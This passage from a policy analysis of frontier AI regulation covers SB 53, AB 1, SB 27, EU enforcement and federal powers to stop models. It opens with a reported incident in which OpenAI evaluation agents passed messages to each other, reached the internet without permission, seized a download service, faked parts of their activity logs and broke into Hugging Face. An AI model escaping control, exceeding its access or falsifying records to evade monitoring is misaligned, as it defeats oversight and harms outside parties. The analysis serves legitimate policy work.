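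Earlier signs went back to May, when agents began leaving messages for each other in the download service. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed the messages and saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that OpenAI didn't need to stop the evaluation. On 5 July, responders shut down the service after discovering that agents had taken it over. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents found another way out the next day. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some of these signs could have prompted an earlier response.

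Outsiders learned most of this because OpenAI chose to publish it. OpenAI also let METR and Redwood Research, the two AI safety groups that later tested its monitoring, study the agents' behaviour. Mission Local reports that the study covered only 26 June to 13 July, and that the researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the company responded. Within those limits, the researchers could explain what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI should have stopped them in May.

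### Did SB 53 require a report?

| Kind of incident under SB 53 | Facts of the case | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to weights, or their theft or alteration, causing death or injury | No known death or injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | An unsupervised cyberattack, but with no sign of harm to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage | No |
| Loss of control causing death or injury | The agents escaped OpenAI's control, but with no known death or injury | No |
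| Deception that gets around the developer's controls | Agents bypassed controls and faked some records | Arguable |

METR and Redwood Research found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. If the agents did this to get around OpenAI's monitoring, they would clearly have deceived the developer, whereas breaking through a barrier isn't necessarily deceptive.

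The Act's exclusion covers deception only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that the Act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was testing hacking skill, not whether its models would deceive the company. OpenAI calls the agents' actions unintended. Some of the misconduct in May also took place in training runs, outside any evaluation.

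It is less clear whether the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", because the Act doesn't define a material increase. The state could argue that agents able to escape and break into another company could do far more damage to a different target. OpenAI could reply that the agents were only looking for test answers, and that it had switched off safeguards that its customers' models have. A cautious company would probably have filed a report anyway.

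Cal OES took the opposite view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. SB 53 requires incident reports only for frontier models, which are defined by a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, but the quoted remark doesn't mention compute. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law wasn't meant to cover every security breach at an AI company, which suggests that the agency thought the hack didn't meet the law's definition of an incident.

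Outsiders don't know how much compute OpenAI used to train either model. If each took fewer than 10^26 operations, OpenAI had no duty to report, however serious the incident, because the Act only encourages reports about smaller models. The claim that the models fell below the law's compute threshold may be true, but it is unproven.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes the earlier bill would have covered the incident. It would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own in a way no user had requested and this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one could show deception. But SB 1047 also had a 10^26 threshold, so the doubt about compute would have remained.

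California sued OpenAI over the incident on 16 November. Lecher (2026), in *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*, reports that the suit alleges violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, which applies to businesses generally. Attorney General Rob Bonta also said OpenAI had failed to provide detailed information on dozens of other incidents.

### When the clock starts

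Even if the events were reportable, officials and OpenAI could have disagreed about when the company discovered them. The table applies three deadlines to each of four possible discovery dates. The 24-hour deadline comes from the pending bill AB 1.

| Possible date of discovery | What OpenAI had found | Due in 15 days | Due in 72 hours | Due in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | 10 June | 29 May | 27 May |
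| 27 June | Suspicious activity linked to a cyber evaluation | 12 July | 30 June | 28 June |
| 5 July | Agents in control of the download service | 20 July | 8 July | 6 July |
| 20 July | A likely link to the Hugging Face breach | 4 August | 23 July | 21 July |

A 15-day deadline would have guaranteed a report before the intrusion began on 11 July only if the discovery had come in May. Under a 72-hour deadline, officials would have received a report on the 5 July events three days before the intrusion. They might not have acted in time, but they could have asked why OpenAI was restarting its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

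A short deadline helps only if somebody at the company recognises what has happened. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication in early July. A law could count the deadline from when any employee responsible for safety or security learns the relevant facts, instead of from when managers agree on what those facts mean.

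### AB 1 and the risk of too many reports

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's summary, AB 1 would expand the definition of a critical safety incident to include the summer's loss-of-control incidents. Developers would have 24 hours to report a critical safety incident, or one hour to tell an authority if lives were at imminent risk. AB 1 would also let Cal OES issue emergency orders to contain an incident.

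Mowshowitz reports that the bill has a lower compute threshold of 10^25, which would make models like those in the Hugging Face case more likely to be covered by the law.

A broader definition could produce more reports than officials can read. Suppose six developers each run a million agent tasks a day, and an agent tries to get around a control in one of every 100,000 tasks. That would be 60 attempts a day, or about 22,000 a year. At two hours per report, Cal OES would need about 24 full-time staff just to read them, and most of the reports would describe failed attempts. Developers would have little reason to leave any out, because they can be penalized for failing to report an incident, and reporting a trivial one takes almost no effort.

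The law could require an immediate report when an agent reaches a system it has no permission to use, and a quarterly count of failed attempts. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to report the internet access in May. The law should also let a developer combine related events in a single report, so that an attack involving 700 agents doesn't require 700 reports. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the sorting of incident information among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

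Fast reports will also contain mistakes. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the more capable of the two models as "pre-release", and a week later it clarified that it had never intended to release that model. The events of May and June became public only later. SB 53 already allows developers to amend their reports. A 24-hour deadline is reasonable if the first report needs only the basic facts and officials don't punish honest errors.

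### Reports on internal use

The model that did most of the hacking had no customers, so SB 53's quarterly summaries of risks from internal use are the routine reports most likely to cover such a model. A large frontier developer can choose another reasonable schedule for these summaries if it tells Cal OES in writing.

Only staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries, and the public can't request them. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. Secrecy lets a developer describe a weakness in its monitoring without telling attackers about it. But outside researchers then can't notice when a company's reassuring summary doesn't match the evidence, as METR did with Anthropic's public statement about the pace of its research.

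The duty covers summaries of a developer's assessments, so officials may never see the underlying evidence. Developers also can't report risks they haven't noticed. If OpenAI had summarised its internal risks at the end of June, the agents' message board might not have been included, since the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't understand its importance a week later. Officials would learn more if developers also had to report basic figures, such as the number of times agents reached the internet without permission and the share of internal work under monitoring.

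### Who can safely report a company

Some problems will reach officials only if an employee reports them. For example, an engineer may know that the company skipped a promised test but publicly reported running it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes the Act's whistleblower rules as a way to enforce its transparency duties. These rules extend Labor Code section 1102.5, a general California law that covers employees in every industry.

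| Rule | Who is protected | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act | The attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem |
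| California, Labor Code 1102.5 | All employees | A violation of law | A government body, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem |
| New York, Labor Law 740 | Employees, former employees and some contractors | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or public body |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act since August 2026 | The company, an authority or, in limited cases, the public |

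SB 53's main addition is protection for whistleblowers who report a danger even when no law has been broken. This matters because California has no minimum safety standard for frontier models, so a company can legally run a serious risk. But SB 53 may not protect an engineer outside the safety team who discovers such a danger, and legislators removed contractors from the bill's protections. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules, though the state's general whistleblower law covers more people than SB 53 does. Illinois also has a general law that protects people who report serious public dangers to the government in good faith.

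SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against covered employees for protected reports, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also have an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to the person who raised a concern.

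### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press gives both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

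The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety.

The public accounts don't establish what information the researchers shared or what OpenAI had authorised, so outsiders can't tell which side is right. SB 53 probably wouldn't protect a safety researcher who gave METR evidence of a serious danger. The researcher might well be a covered employee, but METR is neither a public authority nor part of the company, so it isn't on the Act's list of recipients. Section 1102.5 doesn't cover disclosures to METR either. SB 53 would protect the researcher for taking the same evidence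 to the attorney general, if they had reasonable cause to believe that it showed such a danger.

Companies have legitimate reasons to control what their staff send to outsiders, including protecting trade secrets and preventing leaks. But an evaluator who can discuss only approved subjects with approved staff will have trouble finding what the company would prefer to hide. Legislators could add accredited evaluators to the list of protected recipients and require the evaluators to keep trade secrets confidential. Employees could then answer an evaluator's questions honestly without first deciding whether the matter was serious enough for the attorney general.

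## What happens when a rule is broken or a model is too dangerous?

The state laws let officials punish a developer that broke a rule, but give them almost no power to stop a dangerous model before it hurts anyone. Suppose a developer finds that its new model greatly helps novices produce a biological weapon, publishes that result and releases the model anyway. If the developer followed a vaguely worded framework, California's attorney general would probably have no violation to sue over, and Cal OES could not halt the release.

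### How much does breaking a rule cost?

A company that weighs a fine against a profit will also consider its chance of getting caught:

expected penalty = chance of getting caught × fine

SB 53's highest fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the $500 million in revenue at which the law's main duties begin. If the state catches one violator in five, the expected penalty is $200,000, or 0.04% of revenue. The EU's maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €500 million, both equal €15 million, so the same chance of getting caught gives an expected penalty of €3 million, or 0.6% of turnover. The gap widens for larger companies because the EU's maximum rises with turnover and California's is fixed.

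| Law or proposal | Who can seek the penalty | Most that one violation could cost a company with 10 billion in yearly revenue (dollars or euros) |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Attorney general | $1 million |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | €300 million |
| California, SB 27 (pending) | Attorney general | At least $1 million a day; the bill leaves a percentage of revenue blank |
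| Proposed California ballot initiative | A new state commission; some private parties could also sue | $200 million, if a tenth of the revenue comes from California |

Suppose a company has promised to run a trial with novices, but skipping it would let the company launch a month earlier and earn an extra $20 million. In California, the company would profit from breaking the promise even if the state were certain to find out, so better audits alone could not deter it. In the EU (treating euros and dollars as equal), a company with €10 billion in turnover and a one-in-five chance of getting caught would face an expected penalty of up to €60 million, which is enough to deter it. A company with €2 billion in turnover would face a maximum penalty of €60 million, so its chance of getting caught would have to exceed one in three, which better audits could achieve.

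These sums assume the maximum fines, and actual fines depend on how serious the violation is. But a developer that skips a trial and then lies about it has committed two violations, and a lawsuit can also make internal documents public. Companies that have recently gone public may fear that disclosure more than the fine.

In the American states, a breach goes unpunished if the attorney general does not pursue it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that New York's law expressly rules out private lawsuits. A California Senate press release says that SB 53 creates no new liability for harm caused by AI, so an injured person would have to sue under ordinary law, such as negligence. In the EU, only the Commission can impose these fines, but companies that build products on a model can formally complain to the AI Office about its provider.

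New York's legislature originally passed a tougher bill. It would have set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, and barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul's amendments cut the maximum fines by 90% and removed the ban.

The ballot initiative would go much further than any of these laws. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises California's legislature on budgets, it would make some executives personally liable for up to $1 million per knowing violation. They could also face two to six years in prison for certain wilful conduct. Personal penalties can deter executives who would be willing to let the company pay a fine, but they may also make staff reluctant to put bad news in writing.

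### The enforcement record so far

No developer appears to have paid a penalty under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months. Fortune reported one alleged breach in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model High for cyber capability, and the group argued that this triggered protections against misalignment. OpenAI replied that it had complied, because it read the framework as requiring those protections only for models that can also work autonomously for long periods. The dispute shows how a developer can benefit from ambiguity in its own framework.

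California's biggest case against a frontier developer so far is its November lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion, brought under the state's Unfair Competition Law. That law allows penalties of only up to $2,500 per violation, compared with a maximum fine of $1 million under SB 53, but it also lets a court order a company to change its practices. Officials doubted that the intrusion met SB 53's definition of a reportable incident, which made the older law a safer basis for a lawsuit. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan cites the same doubt as a reason for AB 1, and adds that most of what the public knows about the summer's incidents came from companies' voluntary reports.

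The EU's AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and it does not appear to have announced a fine either. Four months is too short to conclude much. The Commission must send a company preliminary findings and hear its reply before imposing a fine, and the grace period for older models has not yet ended.

### Powers to stop a model

The EU has the broadest power of this kind now in force. If the AI Office can't get enough information from a provider's documents, or wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself. The Commission may then ask the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Act calls this a request, but the maximum fine for refusing is the same as for breaking the rules. Before making such a request, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider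 and accept binding commitments instead.

AB 1 would let Cal OES issue emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident or to make a company disclose information about one. The bill's published summary ties these orders to incidents, so it is unclear whether Cal OES could stop a model that tests had shown to be dangerous but that had not yet caused an incident. The bill would also require developers to assess catastrophic risk before internal use and before release, which would at least give officials earlier warning.

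| Approach | What must happen before the model stops | Does it cover a model used only inside the company? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission asks the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it | Probably not, because the power concerns models on the market |
| AB 1 | Cal OES issues an emergency order | Probably, because the bill covers incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion |
| Court order, as in Anthropic's draft federal bill | The Commerce Department persuades a federal judge | Yes, the draft covers use as well as release |
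| Licensing before release | Nothing; the developer has to wait for approval | Only if the licence covers internal use |

An order also has to be technically possible to carry out. On 18 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed an executive order to speed up independent oversight and advance the creation of an AI "kill switch", according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026). The bills of 7 December include emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). A company can usually cut off its customers' access quickly. It's harder to stop hundreds of agents working inside its own systems, and the company may be unable to stop a model that has copied its weights elsewhere. Regulators would learn more from a shutdown rehearsal than from a written plan.

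### Licensing before release

Emergency powers put the burden on officials, who must notice the danger and act in time. Under licensing, as with new medicines, the developer may not release a model until an official approves it, so the model stays off the market if the evidence is unclear.

The California ballot initiative comes close to this. The Legislative Analyst's Office describes annual certificates that the new commission could change or revoke. Companies would notify the commission before expanding their systems' capabilities, and the commission could delay the expansion in limited circumstances.

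Whether a regulator could keep up depends on what needs a licence. Suppose a review takes five people one month. Reviewing 20 new models a year would take about eight full-time staff, but if developers also needed approval for 180 updates a year, the agency would need more than 80. It could review updates less thoroughly, but it might then miss an important change. Licensing officials also have a reason to be too cautious, because the public will blame them if a model they approved causes a disaster but may never notice if they delay a useful one.

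American courts might also treat requiring a licence to publish model weights as a restriction on speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a licensing board to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and allow prompt review by a court. A frontier AI agency could follow similar rules. But the burden of proof would then return to officials, and licensing would lose much of its advantage over emergency powers.

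### How the US government took two models offline

The United States has no statute requiring a licence, but in June 2026 the federal government stopped two models. Early that month, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

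On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Export controls let the department require a licence before a company sends certain technology abroad or, in some cases, gives foreigners access to it. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system.

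The administration had still not published its framework by October. Conner lists basic questions that outsiders could not answer, including which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. The legal group Protect Democracy has sued to enforce its request for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release any such information.

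Acting without published criteria let the government move quickly. It didn't need a new statute, and it could reach models already on sale. If the danger was real, the 19 days the models were unavailable may have given Anthropic time to improve its safeguards. The episode also showed that officials can take a frontier model off the market when they want to, which many people had doubted.

The harm was mostly to predictability and trust. A rival developing a similar model couldn't know what to change to avoid the same treatment, and outsiders couldn't judge whether the government had been right to stop the models or right to let them return. Days earlier, Heath (2026) had criticised the June order in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking. An official with that much discretion can favour one company over another,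 and a company that expects to need permission again has good reason not to complain.

In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that the action against Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models, permanently damaged relations with allies and the reputation of American technology. It is hard to show after a few months that the damage is permanent, but a foreign hospital or bank that depends on an American model now has to consider that the US government might switch it off without notice.

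The technology industry had expected lighter regulation from President Trump. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that by late June, some in the industry wanted Biden-style regulation back. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* questions whether voluntary testing can work when companies don't know what they would get in return. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) finds the structure of Trump's order useful and mainly faults it for not being mandatory.

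Officials could fix much of this by publishing which kinds of capability trigger a review, who decides, how long a suspension can last and how a company can appeal. The test questions and results could stay classified.

### SB 27's limits on AI research

Taking a model off the market doesn't stop its developer from using it to build the next one. Senator Becker's SB 27 addresses this with two limits on the very largest developers, both due to start on 1 April 2027.

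The bill would cap the share of a company's compute that goes to frontier research and development, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents that do research. It would also bar a company from using a model to automate frontier research for a set time after last changing the model's weights. During this waiting period, the company could still train and test the model, serve it to customers and use it for safety and security. The bill leaves both the percentage and the length of the waiting period blank.

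Suppose the cap is 50% and a company now uses 64 of every 100 chips for research. It could move 14 of them to other work, which would cut its research compute by 22%. Or it could keep all 64 on research and buy 28 more chips to serve customers, so that research uses half of 128. The cap slows a company only as long as it can't expand the rest of its business. According to Mowshowitz, an OpenAI employee who writes as Roon supports other parts of the bill but is uneasy about capping a fraction of compute.

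The waiting period would matter more as AI takes over more of the research. Suppose a company finishes a new model every two months, each model makes research 10% faster than the last, and the waiting period is six months. Its researchers would always be three generations behind the newest model and would work about 25% more slowly than if they could use it. If each generation made research 50% faster, they would work about 70% more slowly. Lifland and colleagues also expect the waiting period to help most once AI has automated the research, while they expect the cap to have a strong immediate effect.

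From July 2027, Cal OES could also set other limits on the pace of progress, or require a minimum share of compute to be used for safety. Data Governance Signal reports that the agency would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options.

Supporters of SB 27 argue that it would allow more time to prepare. Lifland and colleagues hope for a year or so, which they call "quite optimistic", for safety research and for federal and international agreements. Some employees of the affected companies also favor the bill. Mowshowitz lists two OpenAI researchers who welcome it and one at Google DeepMind who hopes Google will support it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is a co-sponsor.

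Even supporters of a waiting period find large gaps in it. Models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations are exempt, and Lifland and colleagues think a new exempt model could probably already beat the older, larger ones that a waiting period of several months would allow. That depends on how large the older models are. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year on average, an exempt model finished today would match one trained six months ago with about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, but would still be well behind one trained with 10^26. The loophole is therefore real but limited, unless efficiency is now improving much faster than sixfold a year.

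Companies could also hand research to start-ups. A start-up could use the newest model straight away, and its work wouldn't count towards the developer's cap, but the developer might still get the results.

The timing may be a bigger problem. Lifland and colleagues expect AI systems to surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027, and the midpoint of one colleague's forecast is May. Even the April start would require a special procedure, such as a two-thirds vote. The limits could come too late if these forecasts are right, and if they are wrong by several years, the state would slow useful research for less benefit.

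Opponents can also argue that the bill treats careful and careless companies alike, and that it trusts officials with very difficult judgements. A cap set too low could delay medical and scientific advances along with dangerous capabilities. Mowshowitz wouldn't have endorsed such a bill a year ago, because he would have feared poor or overly aggressive implementation. He supports it now because he thinks AI could be automating its own development within a year. People who find that unlikely have much less reason to accept the bill's risks. KTVU describes another part of the package as a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, which would be stricter still.

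### Small regulators, relocation and open weights

Critics of strong powers doubt that a state office could use them well. Such an office would have more trouble hiring staff, as auditors do, than raising money. The Legislative Analyst's Office estimates that the ballot initiative's commission would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, and the companies would pay through annual charges of up to 0.5% of their Californian revenue. Four companies with $3 billion each in Californian revenue could therefore contribute up to $60 million a year.

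Companies might also leave. The Legislative Analyst's Office writes that developers could change their research or investment in response to the initiative, but considers the effect uncertain. Whether leaving would exempt a company depends largely on what the law covers. The initiative covers companies that do substantial AI research in California, so a company might avoid it by moving its researchers to Texas. New York's law covers models that operate in the state, so a company could avoid it only by giving up its New York customers.

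New York's approach may also be easier to defend in court. The US Constitution limits how much states can burden interstate commerce, and the Future of Privacy Forum thinks the New York law is more likely than SB 53 to survive a challenge on those grounds because of its territorial limit. SB 27 would be more vulnerable than either, since limiting a company's research affects its customers everywhere.

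Fixed costs favour large companies. A $10 million licence application would take 10% of the budget of a company that spends $100 million a year, but 0.1% of the budget of one that spends $10 billion. Legislators can reduce this advantage by exempting smaller developers or setting fees according to revenue. Mowshowitz argues that the two California bills would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage, because only frontier developers face the meaningful restrictions. His argument is more convincing for SB 27 than for AB 1, whose lower spending cutoff would include many start-ups.

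Open-weight models are a more basic obstacle because anyone can download their weights. An order to withdraw one would remove the official copy but leave thousands of others running. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control once they publish the weights, so export controls can work only at certain chokepoints. The most obvious time to act is before publication, but Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate these models. American law may not reach weights published abroad. Recall powers therefore work best for models that run only on their developers' own servers.

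### Federal override and Anthropic's leaked bill

Congress could replace the state laws with a stronger national one, a weaker one or nothing at all. In September 2026 Senate negotiators were debating a bill that would make companies responsible for designing safe AI products and would involve the federal courts, Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. In the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced the bipartisan FRONTIER Act in July.

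On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the bill would let the government block a model only if the risk were imminent and as severe as the catastrophic risks that California's law covers. The Commerce Department would then have to prove its case to a federal court. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

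The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which make up most of SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois. It would not override state laws on child safety or civil rights. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and a developer could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. They would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours.

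Safety advocates were furious. Stanciuc reports that Shakeel Hashim of the AI publication Transformer found the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act because evaluators could certify themselves and blocking a model would be much harder. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The draft would thus have kept the conflict of interest from letting companies choose their auditors, and removed the states' power to correct it.

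In a reply quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company still wanted Congress to override state safety laws only narrowly, and only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. He promised to clarify that states would keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. He defended the damage thresholds as copied from California law but agreed it was probably time to reconsider them. He also argued that the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse, so a court should apply a meaningful standard of proof.

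How much proof officials should need before suspending a model depends on how much a mistake would cost. Suppose a suspension of a few weeks would cost the developer and its customers $500 million, and the feared disaster would cost $100 billion. Suspending the model is worthwhile on average if the chance of disaster exceeds 0.5%. A court that required officials to show that disaster was more likely than not would reject nearly every worthwhile suspension. But if officials only have to show a small chance, they can exaggerate it, and it is hard to prove them wrong.

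Mowshowitz concludes that the government should take the model down first and argue afterwards. Cimino compared the proposed court power to existing law on urgent dangers at work. Mowshowitz points out that under that law, officials can get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. A federal statute could combine the two positions by letting an agency suspend a model at once on published grounds. The order would lapse after perhaps ten days unless a judge extended it. The agency could respond quickly, and a company facing a political vendetta would not have to wait long for a hearing.

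Cimino also wrote that the draft would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. The Commerce Department could therefore have kept using the method it used in June, and would have had little reason to use the new court procedure, which demanded much more proof.
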